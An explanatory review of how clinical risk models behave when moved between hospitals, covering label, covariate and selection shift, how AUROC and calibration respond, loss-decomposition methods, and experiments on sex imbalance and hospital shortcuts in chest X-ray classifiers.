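Lasko and colleagues report that hospitals using LOINC, a standard catalogue of laboratory codes, may file equivalent tests under different codes. Results can also come in different units, sometimes mislabeled, even within a single dataset. A model that looks for hospital A's code in hospital B's records will treat a test as missing even though B performed it.

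Some differences come from human judgement. Butler and colleagues mention the Glasgow coma scale, a consciousness score that can vary with the examiner, and body mass index, which is less accurate when patients report it than when clinics measure it. Suppose B's nurses give higher severity scores than A's, so that half of the patients they put at level 1 would have been at level 0 at A. The sum over u applies again, where u is now the level that A's nurses would have chosen. The true risk at B's level 1 is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 15% = 12.5%, so the model's prediction of 15% is too high.

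The definition of the outcome can also change. Butler and colleagues give the example of sepsis, whose official criteria moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or respiratory distress. A model trained on the old labels may predict them well and still be wrong about the new ones.

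Whether a patient has a test result can also help predict the outcome. Suppose 5% of patients at both hospitals have a serious infection. At A, doctors order a blood lactate test only for the 10% of patients they are worried about. Of the patients they test, 32% have the infection, compared with 2% of the rest (0.10 × 32% + 0.90 × 2% = 5%). B tests everyone on admission. Patients with a lactate result therefore have a 32% risk of infection at A and a 5% risk at B, even though the two hospitals have identical patients.

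A model that also uses the lactate value has the same problem. If the distribution of lactate values depends only on whether the patient is infected, the odds of infection at a given value are about nine times as high at A as at B, because A's doctors had already picked out the likely cases.

Sicker patients get more tests. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients in class 4 of a standard physical status scale had laboratory results on five times as many days as patients in class 1, the healthiest.

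*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) proves that a change in testing habits is just covariate shift if the model's inputs include which tests are missing, and doctors order tests either at random or because of features that are always recorded. In the lactate example, A's doctors would meet the second condition if they chose whom to test by recorded age and temperature. If they go by something they notice but don't record, such as a grey complexion, having a test is a proxy for that observation at A, but not at a hospital that tests everyone.

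Hiding the pattern of missing tests from a model may not protect it from a change in testing practice. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, studied 31,692 intensive-care patients at one American hospital, where doctors test patients differently at weekends. They trained each type of model twice, on weekday admissions and on an equal number of weekend admissions, and evaluated both versions on other weekend patients. They compared the versions by C-index, which resembles the AUROC but ranks patients by survival time. The two versions differed by 0.016 for a neural network that ignored the timing and absence of tests, and by 0.011 for a similar network that received this information as inputs.

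Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring the testing process harms transfer. Their results are too imprecise to support this, with standard deviations of about 0.01. But ignoring the process did not visibly protect the model either, which makes sense because the remaining values still come from patients whom doctors chose to test.

Transferring a model can also change what doctors do. A printed score chart shows them that a missing cholesterol result affects the score, so they are likely to start ordering the test differently. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* argues that if software reads the records in the background instead, doctors may never learn which inputs it uses, and their habits may stay the same.

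### Different treatment, different outcomes

Identical patients with identical records can have different outcomes if their hospitals treat them differently. Lasko and colleagues discuss a 1997 model that predicted deaths among pneumonia inpatients. Patients with asthma were more likely to survive than others, because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. The model was right about patients who received the hospital's usual care. But its developers wanted to know who could safely go home, and patients with asthma would have been in much greater danger there.

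A move to another hospital is a milder version of the same mistake, since B's usual care may not be A's. Suppose that patients with a certain record, including asthma, have a 5% risk of dying if they go to intensive care and a 20% risk on an ordinary ward. If A sends 90% of them to intensive care and B sends 30%, the risks are

A: 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 20% = 6.5%

B: 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 20% = 15.5%

This is the frailty formula with treatment in place of u, and it is probably too simple. A hospital with few intensive-care beds keeps them for the sickest patients, so the risks within each treatment group would also change.

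A past treatment can also be one of the model's inputs. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts severe dementia within two years from a blood or spinal-fluid marker and from whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's symptoms. At a clinic where doctors prescribe donepezil late, a prescription means that severe dementia is close. A model from that clinic will raise false alarms at one where doctors prescribe the drug at the first signs, because patients taking it there have a much lower two-year risk. Like the lactate test, the prescription is useful for prediction mainly because it reflects the doctor's opinion, rather than because of the drug's effect on the patient.

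Butler and colleagues would leave donepezil out and rely on the marker, which should mean the same at both clinics. This makes the model less accurate where it was developed. They accept that keeping the drug may be better if the loss at the new clinic is small.

### Who gets into the data

A hospital's training data contain only some of the patients the model is meant to describe. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the outcome among the patients in the data are

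odds among all patients with record X × P(included | Y=1, X) / P(included | Y=0, X)

If inclusion depends only on X (covariate shift), the ratio is 1. If it depends only on Y (label shift), the ratio is the same for every patient. If it depends on both, the ratio differs from patient to patient, and no single correction works for all of them.

Suppose A loses track of half the level-1 patients who have the outcome, perhaps because they die at home, and keeps all the others. The true risk is 15%, but the risk in A's records is 0.075/0.925, or about 8%. The model learns 8%, which is too low even for A's own patients. Testing it on more of A's records will seem to confirm the 8%, because those records are missing patients in the same way.

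Researchers can introduce the same fault when they assemble a dataset. Lasko and colleagues describe sepsis datasets in which the records of positive cases cover the time from admission to the onset of sepsis, while those of negative cases cover the whole stay. Time since admission then helps predict the label for a reason unrelated to the disease.

Admission criteria can make unrelated conditions appear related. In an example from Butler and colleagues, a specialised hospital with strict admission criteria trains a model of readmission for heart failure. Heart failure and severe asthma are unrelated in the population, but either can lead to admission. In an extreme case, a fifth of the district's heart-failure patients have severe heart failure, whether or not they also have severe asthma, and the hospital admits only those with at least one of the two severe conditions. Every admitted patient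 without severe asthma then has severe heart failure, but only a fifth of those with severe asthma do. As a result, asthma appears to protect against readmission at this hospital, but it would not appear to do so at a community hospital that admits everyone.

Butler and colleagues suggest weighting each patient by 1/P(admission), which requires data on people who were not admitted. The weighting would still fail in the extreme case, where patients with neither severe condition have no chance of admission and so never appear in the training data.

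### Too few patients, or none

Even when P(Y|X) is the same at both hospitals, A may have had too few patients of the kind common at B to estimate their risk precisely. If A supplies 500 patients instead of 1,000, only about 50 are at level 2, and the standard error of the estimated risk there rises from 4.9 percentage points to √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7. With a true risk of 40%, an estimate of 30% or 50% would not be surprising, and half of B's patients would be assigned that estimate.

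Real records are much sparser than this. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 combinations, more than A has patients, so a model has to estimate a patient's risk partly from similar patients. This works only if patients the model treats as similar have similar risks.

If A has no patients at level 2, its data do not define a risk there. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) states formally that the conditional probability P(Y|X=x) is unique only for values of x that occur, apart from a set of probability zero, and can take any value from 0 to 1 elsewhere. Two models could therefore match A's true risks for every patient A sees, and so both be correct at A, yet predict 5% and 95% at level 2. It is also impossible to measure from such data how much the two hospitals' risks differ. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) criticises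 earlier error bounds for including this difference in P(Y|X), which can take arbitrary values where the source has no patients. One way to find out what models do in such a region is to leave a group out of the training data on purpose, as later experiments do.

### What B can see before it has outcomes

Comparing B's records with A's immediately shows the shortage of level-2 patients. It also shows missing laboratory codes, values in the wrong units and a test that A performs on a tenth of its patients and B on all of them. Such a comparison can show that the hospitals record things differently, but not how much the risks differ as a result.

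Features can sometimes rule out an explanation. Half of B's patients are at level 2, which pure label shift from A could not produce. Only 27.6% of A's patients with the outcome are at level 2, so under label shift the share at B would be only 27.6% even if every patient there had the outcome.

But no number of patient records without outcomes can confirm which kind of shift occurred. Hospital C's patients divide about 57/30/13 across the three levels, which is what label shift would produce if C's outcome rate were 27%, but covariate shift is compatible with any mix of patients. Under covariate shift, A's original risks would be correct at C, and C's outcome rate would be about 15%. The risk at level 2 would be 40% under covariate shift and 59% under label shift. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues make the same point about the general problem, which has no answer without an assumption about what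 stays the same.

Frailty is also invisible in this sense, because a level-1 patient's record looks the same at both hospitals. B could assess its own patients' frailty, but it would also need to know the share of frail patients at A and how much frailty raises the risk. Differences in treatment, outcome definition and follow-up may also leave no trace in X. Staff at the two hospitals can often identify these differences by comparing protocols, but B needs outcome data to measure their effect.

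Hospital B needs outcomes for about 140 level-1 patients for the gap between 15% and 22% to be twice its standard error. Since 30% of B's patients are at level 1, it would have to follow about 470 patients in all. The result would show that 15% is too low, but differences in frailty, treatment or measurement could each explain the 22%. Outcomes at the other two levels would help to test for label shift, which would multiply the odds by the same factor, about 1.6, at all three levels.

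## What accuracy measures do when only the patient mix changes

Once hospital B has outcomes for enough of its patients, it can score the model and compare the result with hospital A's. The patient mix alone can change the score, so a lower score at B doesn't necessarily mean that the predictions are wrong there.

### Three hospitals with the same correct risks

In the original two-hospital example, without frailty or other complications, the true risks at the three severity levels are 10%, 15% and 40% in every hospital, and the model predicts them exactly. We add a hospital D that treats only milder cases.

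| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at levels 0 / 1 / 2 | 60% / 30% / 10% | 20% / 30% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 0% |
| Outcome rate | 14.5% | 26.5% | 12% |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Average log loss | 0.389 | 0.528 | 0.364 |
| PPV of alerts at level 1 and above | 21% | 31% | 15% |

Every prediction behind this table is correct, but the model's advantage over random guessing is less than half as large at hospital D as at hospital A. Log loss, where lower is better, ranks the hospitals in the opposite order. D does best because its patients' outcomes are the most certain, and B does worst.

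D's AUROC is low because its patients are so alike. Half of those with the outcome are at level 0 and half at level 1, while 61% of those without it are at level 0. A random patient with the outcome therefore scores above a random patient without it in 0.5 × 0.61 = 31% of pairs, and the two tie in another 50%. Counting ties as half gives 0.56. In general, if every prediction equals the true risk,

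AUROC = 1/2 + (average gap in risk between two random patients) / (4 × outcome rate × (1 − outcome rate))

The average gap is 6.9 percentage points at A, 14.1 at B and 2.4 at D. If all of a hospital's patients had the same risk, the AUROC would be 0.5 even if the model estimated that risk exactly. So a difference in a sepsis alert's AUROC between hospitals, for example, does not by itself show that the alert's predictions are wrong at any of them.

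*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) separates the two effects in a simulation by comparing a model trained at the source with an "oracle" based on the target's true distribution. The shift cannot make the oracle wrong about the target, but the oracle's AUROC and accuracy still change as the shift grows, because outcomes for the target's patients become easier or harder to predict. A's model is an oracle in this sense at hospital D, since no model that uses only the severity score could do better than 0.56.

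### Cause and effect

In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2025) argues that which measure should stay the same depends on whether the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features. The distinction comes from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2012). Prognosis often involves predicting in the causal direction, for example when age and cholesterol contribute to a later heart attack. Diagnosis is often anti-causal, because a heart attack already under way produces the chest pain and the abnormal electrocardiogram.

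Van Amsterdam assumes that causes differ in how common they are between hospitals but have the same effects everywhere. He defines a shift in case mix as a change in the distribution of the cause. This is covariate shift for a prognostic model and label shift for a diagnostic model. Elayan and colleagues use "case-mix shift" only for covariate shift. Van Amsterdam then proves two theorems.

Under covariate shift with overlap, a model that predicts the true risk for every kind of patient at the source hospital also does so at the target. Its calibration error is zero at both, because it is an average of errors that are all zero, whatever the patient mix.

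**Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the outcome whose predicted risk is above a threshold, and **specificity** is the share of patients without the outcome whose predicted risk is at or below it. Each is calculated within one outcome group. Under label shift, P(X|Y) is the same at both hospitals, so sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC are the same too. This is true of any model, even a badly calibrated one.

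Hospital C, which differed from A by label shift in the previous section, illustrates the second theorem. A's model has an AUROC of 0.64 at C, the same as at A, even though every prediction for C's patients is too low. The predictions average 15%, while 27% of these patients have the outcome. At D, the AUROC falls even though every prediction is right.

The first theorem requires more than calibration in the usual sense. A model that gives every patient A's average risk of 14.5% is calibrated at A but 12 percentage points too low at B, even though the shift is purely covariate. The straight line fitted at A in an earlier section is off by an average of 3.2 percentage points per patient at A and 5.9 at B. Van Amsterdam acknowledges that the average calibration of an imperfect model will generally change.

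Each theorem covers only the measure that stays the same. The other measure usually changes, but not always. Van Amsterdam describes a covariate shift in which two changes in the patients' risks cancel out and leave the AUROC unchanged. His suggestion that discrimination improves when fewer patients have risks near 50% is not a reliable rule. B has more such patients than A but a higher AUROC, because its patients' risks are more spread out.

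In a third case, features and outcome share a cause, as when smoking leads to both yellow fingers and lung cancer. A change in the number of smokers, like a change in frailty, can alter both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y), so the theorems' guarantees no longer apply.

### The simulation

Van Amsterdam illustrates the theorems with three imaginary settings: screening, general practice and a hospital. In the prognostic version, he draws each patient's true risk from a beta distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1. Its parameters are (2, 20) for screening, (5, 10) for general practice and (10, 20) for the hospital. The feature X is the log odds of the patient's true risk. In the diagnostic version, the disease rate is 20%, 33% or 50%. X is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 1 in patients with the disease and 0 in the others.

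He trains a prognostic model and a diagnostic model in each of three settings, then tests all six models in every setting. As the theorems imply, the prognostic models stay calibrated while their AUROC changes, and the diagnostic models keep the same AUROC while their calibration changes.

For the true risks in the prognostic version, the formula above gives AUROCs of about 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 at the hospital. General practice and the hospital have the same average risk, one third, so the fall from 0.65 to 0.61 comes entirely from the narrower spread of risks at the hospital. In the diagnostic version, the AUROC is 0.76 in all three settings, but a model developed in screening that predicts a 20% risk for a patient should predict 50% for the same patient at the hospital.

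The simulated data satisfy the theorems' assumptions exactly, so the simulation only illustrates the algebra. Empirical studies are needed to determine whether real prognostic and diagnostic models behave this way.

### The registry test

To test the theory on real models, van Amsterdam used a published review of prediction models in cardiovascular disease. He kept the models with an AUROC from both the original study and at least one later validation, which left 1,170 validations of 342 models. For each validation he calculated the relative change

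(new AUROC − original AUROC) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

so that a fall from 0.76 to 0.70, for example, is a loss of 23%. If diagnostic models were purely anti-causal and the samples were unlimited, this change would always be zero for them. Real models are not so pure and real samples vary by chance, so he predicted only that the change would vary more among prognostic models. It did: its variance was about 8.2 times as large (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

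The result agrees with the theory but is weak support for it. Only 16 validations, covering 11 models, were of diagnostic models. The test van Amsterdam used to compare the variances assumes independent observations, but each model had more than three validations on average. Other differences between the two groups could also have contributed. Small validation samples make the AUROC vary more, and the same absolute change counts for more when the original AUROC was low. Long follow-up also leaves more time for treatment to differ between hospitals. The review had no numerical data on calibration, so it could not test the other half of the theory, that prognostic models should stay better calibrated.

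Real features are also rarely all causes or all effects. A model that diagnoses heart attacks from chest pain and age uses an effect and a cause. And a disease is seldom a single condition that looks the same everywhere. Van Amsterdam cites reviews of diagnostic tests in which sensitivity and specificity varied with how common the disease was, a pattern called the spectrum effect. The thrombosis model that Wan and colleagues describe followed the same pattern and did worse in general practice.

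For prognostic models, van Amsterdam concedes that unrecorded factors such as frailty can spoil calibration if they differ between hospitals.

His framework implies that when a model's discrimination and calibration both stay the same at a new hospital, the reason may only be that the patients there are much like the old ones. The model passes a harder test when its discrimination changes as predicted and its calibration holds.

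### What AUROC to expect

A hospital can calculate the AUROC it should expect from its own patient mix before it has any outcomes. It runs the model on its patients and assumes that the predicted risks are correct. A patient with a predicted risk of 40% then counts as 0.4 of a patient with the outcome and 0.6 of a patient without it. The AUROC calculated from these fractional patients is called the **model-based c-statistic** ("c-statistic" is another name for the AUROC when the outcome is yes or no). For hospital D it is 0.56.

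Once the outcomes are known, the hospital compares the observed AUROC with this benchmark. If the two agree, the difference in patient mix is enough to explain any change in AUROC since development. If the observed value is lower, the features predict the outcome less well than the model's predicted risks imply.

In *Model-Based ROC Curve*, Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021) extend the benchmark from the AUROC to the whole ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Their example model has a single, normally distributed feature and is correct where it was developed. They halve the feature's standard deviation in the "narrower" populations and its effect on the log odds in those with a "weaker" relation.

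| New population | Observed AUROC | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix, same relation | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Narrower mix, same relation | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Same mix, weaker relation | 0.641 | 0.740 |
| Narrower mix, weaker relation | 0.584 | 0.641 |

The two middle rows have the same observed AUROC, but only in the third is the model wrong.

They also developed two models on 1,074 patients from one trial in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and tested them on 832 patients from another. For flare-ups of any severity, the benchmark curve stayed close to the original curve but the observed curve was lower, so the patient mix could not explain the drop in accuracy. For severe flare-ups, all three curves roughly agreed, though only 73 patients in the second trial had a severe flare-up.

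### Twenty-three heart models

Researchers have also applied the benchmark to published models for acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and unstable angina. They screened 269 models and tried to test them on patients from five large clinical trials, the earliest of which began in 1975. Only 23 models used features and outcomes that a suitable trial had recorded, and testing these produced 28 validations.

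The median c-statistic was 0.76 at development and 0.70 in the trials. Trials select their participants, which tends to make them more alike than patients in ordinary practice. The median benchmark was 0.71, so the models discriminated about as well as anyone could expect among patients that similar.

Calibration was much worse. In the median validation, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 40% of the outcome rate. At a treatment threshold of half the outcome rate, 32% of the models would have done more harm than a simple policy such as treating no one. The fall in AUROC was mostly harmless, and checking only the AUROC would have missed these more important errors.

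The benchmark did not reveal those errors because it hardly changes when the predicted odds are wrong by the same factor for every patient, a kind of miscalibration that leaves the ranking unaffected. At hospital C, the benchmark is 0.65 and the observed AUROC 0.64, although the true outcome rate is nearly twice the predicted rate. Much of the error in the heart models was of this kind. Shifting every patient's log odds by one constant, as in the correction for label shift, cut the median error from 40% of the outcome rate to 16%. Sadatsafavi and colleagues therefore combine the comparison of curves with a check that the average prediction matches the outcome rate. They prove that, in a large enough population, a model that passes both checks is calibrated in the usual sense.

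Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, add a second benchmark. They adjust the model's intercept and overall slope to the new outcomes, then recalculate the expected c-statistic. Any difference between the two benchmarks comes from errors in the original model's predictions. In their example, a model of death after brain injury, developed on patients from 19 European centres, had an expected c-statistic of 0.85 in those centres and 0.83 at 36 centres outside Europe, a small loss due to patient mix. Adjusting the model to the outcomes outside Europe lowered the expected c-statistic there to 0.78, so most of the loss came from errors in the model's predictions.

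The AUROC also varies by chance. In the simulated hospitals, with 200 patients each and an outcome rate of around 15%, its standard deviation was about 0.05. At a single hospital of that size, the AUROC could fall from 0.76 to 0.70 with no shift at all.

### Comparing the patients first

In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) recommend a three-step method that measures how much the new patients differ from those used to develop the model before judging its performance.

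1. Measure the difference between the two groups of patients. One way is to train a "membership model" which, like Tuwani and Beam's classifiers, predicts which group a patient comes from. It uses the outcome as well as the features, and its c-statistic shows how easy the groups are to tell apart. Another way is to compare the mean and the standard deviation of the predicted log odds.
2. Measure the model's calibration and discrimination in the new group.
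3. Interpret the second step in the light of the first. Good performance among similar patients shows only that the result is reproducible, while good performance among different patients is evidence that the model transfers.

They tried this on a model for deep vein thrombosis, developed in primary care, and three other groups of patients.

| | Development | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
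| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Secondary care |
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| Share with a clot | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Membership c-statistic | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Model's AUROC | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Actual odds / predicted odds | 1 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.90 |

The last row converts Debray and colleagues' calibration intercepts into ratios of odds. The AUROC rose in the two groups that differed most from the development patients. They had expected this because the predicted risks were more spread out in both groups. Group 3 had the highest AUROC, but the model underestimated its patients' odds by almost half. Group 1 was most like the development patients, yet it had the lowest AUROC and the model's predictions for it were systematically too high. Its features were distributed much as they were in the development patients, so a change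 in P(X) is an unlikely explanation.

The method relies on judgement and does not measure how much each cause contributes to a change in performance. Because the membership model includes the outcome, it can distinguish two groups that differ in P(X), P(Y|X) or both. It also needs the original patients' records, which people testing a published model often don't have. Debray and colleagues ask developers to at least report the mean and standard deviation of the predicted log odds.

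### Splitting the loss in two

If the performance measure is an average of one loss per patient, such as the log loss, a change in it can be divided exactly. Let L_A(x) be the model's expected loss for patients with record x at A, and L_B(x) the same at B. The formula in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) can then be written as

loss at B − loss at A = Σ [P_B(x) − P_A(x)] L_A(x) + Σ P_B(x) [L_B(x) − L_A(x)]

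The first sum changes the patient mix and keeps A's risks. The second keeps B's mix and changes the risks.

In the frailty example, B's level-1 patients have a 22% risk but A's model predicts 15%, and the other levels are as before. The model's log loss rises from 0.389 at A to 0.565 at B, an increase of 0.176. The change in patient mix accounts for 0.139 of this and the changed risk at level 1 for 0.036.

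The formula breaks down where A has no patients, because L_A(x) is then undefined. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get around this by comparing risks only among the kinds of patients that both hospitals have. They define a shared population in which the share of patients with record x is proportional to

P_A(x) P_B(x) / [P_A(x) + P_B(x)]

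This is large only where both hospitals have many such patients. In the example, the shared population divides 39/39/22 across the three levels. The change in loss now has three parts:

- from A's mix to the shared mix, with A's risks: 0.050
- from A's risks to B's risks, within the shared mix: 0.048
- from the shared mix to B's mix, with B's risks: 0.078

The part due to P(Y|X) is now 0.048 rather than 0.036, although the hospitals are the same. It is larger because level-1 patients, whose risk differs between the hospitals, make up 39% of the shared population but 30% of B's. The split therefore depends on the reference population. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions are possible and report that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice.

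With real records, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Calculate the model's average loss on patients from each hospital, leaving out those used for training.
2. Train a classifier to tell from the features which hospital a patient comes from.
3. Weight each of A's patients by the estimated probability of coming from B, and each of B's by the probability of coming from A. (This assumes equal numbers from each; otherwise the weights need an adjustment.) Patients who clearly belong to one hospital get little weight.
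4. Calculate the weighted average loss in each group. These are the losses in the shared population under A's risks and under B's.
5. Subtract neighbouring values to get the three parts, and repeat on resampled data to estimate their uncertainty.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on American census data, where they could create a known shift. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, leaving out education, and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 percentage points of the fall to P(Y|X), with a standard error of about 1, and about 2 points to P(X). When they added education to the model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Education plays the same role here as frailty does in the hospital example.

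In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. The method attributed 17.2 points of the fall in accuracy to people rarely or never seen in training, and almost nothing to the other two parts.

These experiments show that the method can identify a shift when the relevant difference is large and known. The method is harder to apply to hospital records. Tuwani and Beam found that intensive-care patients from different hospitals were easy to tell apart, and in such cases the shared population may consist of few and unusual patients. If there is no overlap, the method does not apply. It also requires patient records from A and outcomes from B. It cannot use the AUROC as its accuracy measure, because the AUROC is calculated from pairs of patients.

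Even a perfect split does not show how much a better model would help. In the example, predicting the true risks would give a log loss of 0.560 at B, compared with 0.565 for A's model, so retraining could remove at most 0.005 of the 0.176 increase. Most of the 0.036 attributed to P(Y|X) arises because outcomes are harder to predict at a 22% risk than at a 15% risk, even when the risk estimates are exact. Loss can also fall when predictions become less accurate. If the risk at level 1 fell to 8% at B, the model's prediction of 15% would be nearly twice too high, but its loss at that level would fall from 0.423 to 0.301, and the part due to P(Y|X) would be negative. B therefore still has to check calibration to find out whether the predicted risks are right.

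How the accuracy loss splits between P(X) and P(Y|X) also depends on the features used. Cai and colleagues compared two neural networks that classify land use from satellite images, applying the split to each network's internal features. An ordinary network lost 7.4 points of accuracy on later images, all of it attributed to P(X). A second network, trained to make the features of old and new images indistinguishable, lost 7.0 points, of which 5.3 were attributed to P(Y|X). Its training had removed most of the difference between the two periods' features, but the relation between those features and land use was no longer the same in both periods.

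A model can also become much worse for one group of patients with little change in the average. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* proposes first checking whether a shift in P(X) or P(Y|X) has greatly worsened performance in some subgroup, then searching for the variables that explain it. In the frailty example, this search would identify the level-1 patients, who account for the entire change in P(Y|X) but are only 30% of B's patients.

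## Experiments that change who is in the training data

Population bias is the mismatch between the people a model learned from and the people it will serve. The most direct way to study it is to take a large collection of records, choose who goes into the training set, and see how the model changes. Splitting a loss of accuracy into parts works in the other direction, from the loss back to a cause.

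Such mismatches are easy to create. Dockès and colleagues describe a 2017 competition to predict lung cancer from CT scans. The patients in the data were smokers who had not recently had illnesses such as pneumonia, so the winning model might mistake other diseases for cancer in a more general population. Age, ethnicity and social position also affect who takes part in medical research. A second dataset may not expose the problem, because people who are hard to recruit for one study are often hard to recruit for another.

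### When it matters that a group is scarce

If women are rare at the source hospital and common at the target hospital, and each patient's sex can be determined from the record, then the two hospitals differ in P(X). This difference alone is covariate shift, and with enough data it does not harm a model that can represent women's risks.

Suppose an X-ray finding means a 30% risk of disease in men and a 15% risk in women, and 900 of the 1,000 training patients with the finding are men. A model that estimates the risk separately for each sex is right on average for both, but its estimate for women has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for men. Training on ten times as many patients in the same proportions would reduce the standard error for women to 1.1 points.

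Now suppose the model has to give both sexes the same risk, either because nobody recorded sex or because the model's form has no room for the difference. It learns the average,

0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 15% = 28.5%

which is nearly twice the true risk for women. More data in the same proportions would not help. Equal numbers of men and women would change the prediction to 22.5%, which is 7.5 points too high for women and 7.5 points too low for men. Balancing has only moved some of the error from women to men.

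Varying the share of women therefore helps to tell these cases apart. If the problem is too few women in the training data, replacing some men with women should only slightly worsen the model's performance on men. In the example, cutting the number of men from 900 to 500 raises their standard error only from 1.5 to 2.0 points. If a single model can't fit both groups well, its performance on men should fall by about as much as its performance on women improves.

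### Men, women and chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to recognise 14 chest diseases in a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They varied the share of training images that came from women (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), but kept the size of the dataset and the number of images with each disease for each sex the same. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data, then checked the results with two other network designs and with CheXpert, a collection from Stanford.

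Networks trained on one sex had a lower AUROC for the other. When one sex supplied only a quarter of the training images, its average AUROC across the diseases was still significantly lower than with equal numbers of both sexes. For either sex, training on that sex alone gave an AUROC that did not differ significantly from that of balanced training.

This looks much more like an effect of too little data from one sex than of a single model having to compromise between the sexes. One network performed about as well on both sexes as two specialised networks did, so it was flexible enough to represent both. But the 20 splits reuse the same X-rays, so significance tests that treat the splits as independent overstate the certainty of the differences. The experiment also measured only AUROC, not calibration.

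Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) found a less consistent pattern in skin cancer. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, they trained networks to separate malignant from benign lesions at seven sex ratios, using about 3,500 images each time. They kept malignant and benign lesions equal in number, balanced the ages within each sex and tested every network on equal numbers of men and women. Their standard network did better for men when men made up 75%, 95% or 100% of the training images. It did equally well for both sexes when women made up 50%, 75% or 95%, and better for women only when all the images were of women. The network apparently needed fewer than 200 images of men to do as well for men as for women, but it still did worse for women when trained on nearly 900 images of them.

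Raumanns and colleagues also found that the network performed best on each sex when it trained on that sex alone, which suggests that training on both involves some compromise. They ran each condition with only five random seeds and did no significance tests, so small differences could be noise. The asymmetry between the sexes is still a reason to doubt any general rule about what share of the training data a group needs.

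Changing a model's training data is a stronger test of whether underrepresentation causes a performance gap than observing an existing model. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women on CheXpert, where about two-thirds of the X-rays are of men. The gap could arise because there are fewer X-rays of women or because the women's diagnoses are harder. Raumanns and colleagues mention *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, in which a network trained on equal numbers of men and women still detected the disease better in women.

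### The network that recognised the hospital

Larrazabal and colleagues made sure that each disease was equally common in men and women, so the network could not use a patient's sex as a clue to the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed what happens when a network can use the patient's hospital as such a clue.

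"Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs" used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the NIH's own hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A neural network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals together, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone.

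The combined figure is so high because most patients with pneumonia were at Mount Sinai and most patients without it were at the NIH. Ranking patients only by hospital would have scored 0.861. The network could have done this, since a second network, trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. But covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

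To test whether networks use this, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals together | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
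| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new patients from the same two hospitals. In Indiana it did not improve, and apparently did somewhat worse. The gain at the two hospitals is clear, but the decline in Indiana is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals for the highest and lowest Indiana figures, 0.65–0.82 and 0.55–0.73, also overlap.

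The network was correctly specified. It learned P(Y|X) for the pooled patients, among whom an X-ray with Mount Sinai's token did carry a higher risk of pneumonia, but the token has no predictive value in Indiana. All five training sets had equal numbers of patients from each hospital, so comparing those numbers would not have revealed a problem in any of them. The problem arose when pneumonia was more common in one hospital's patients than in the other's.

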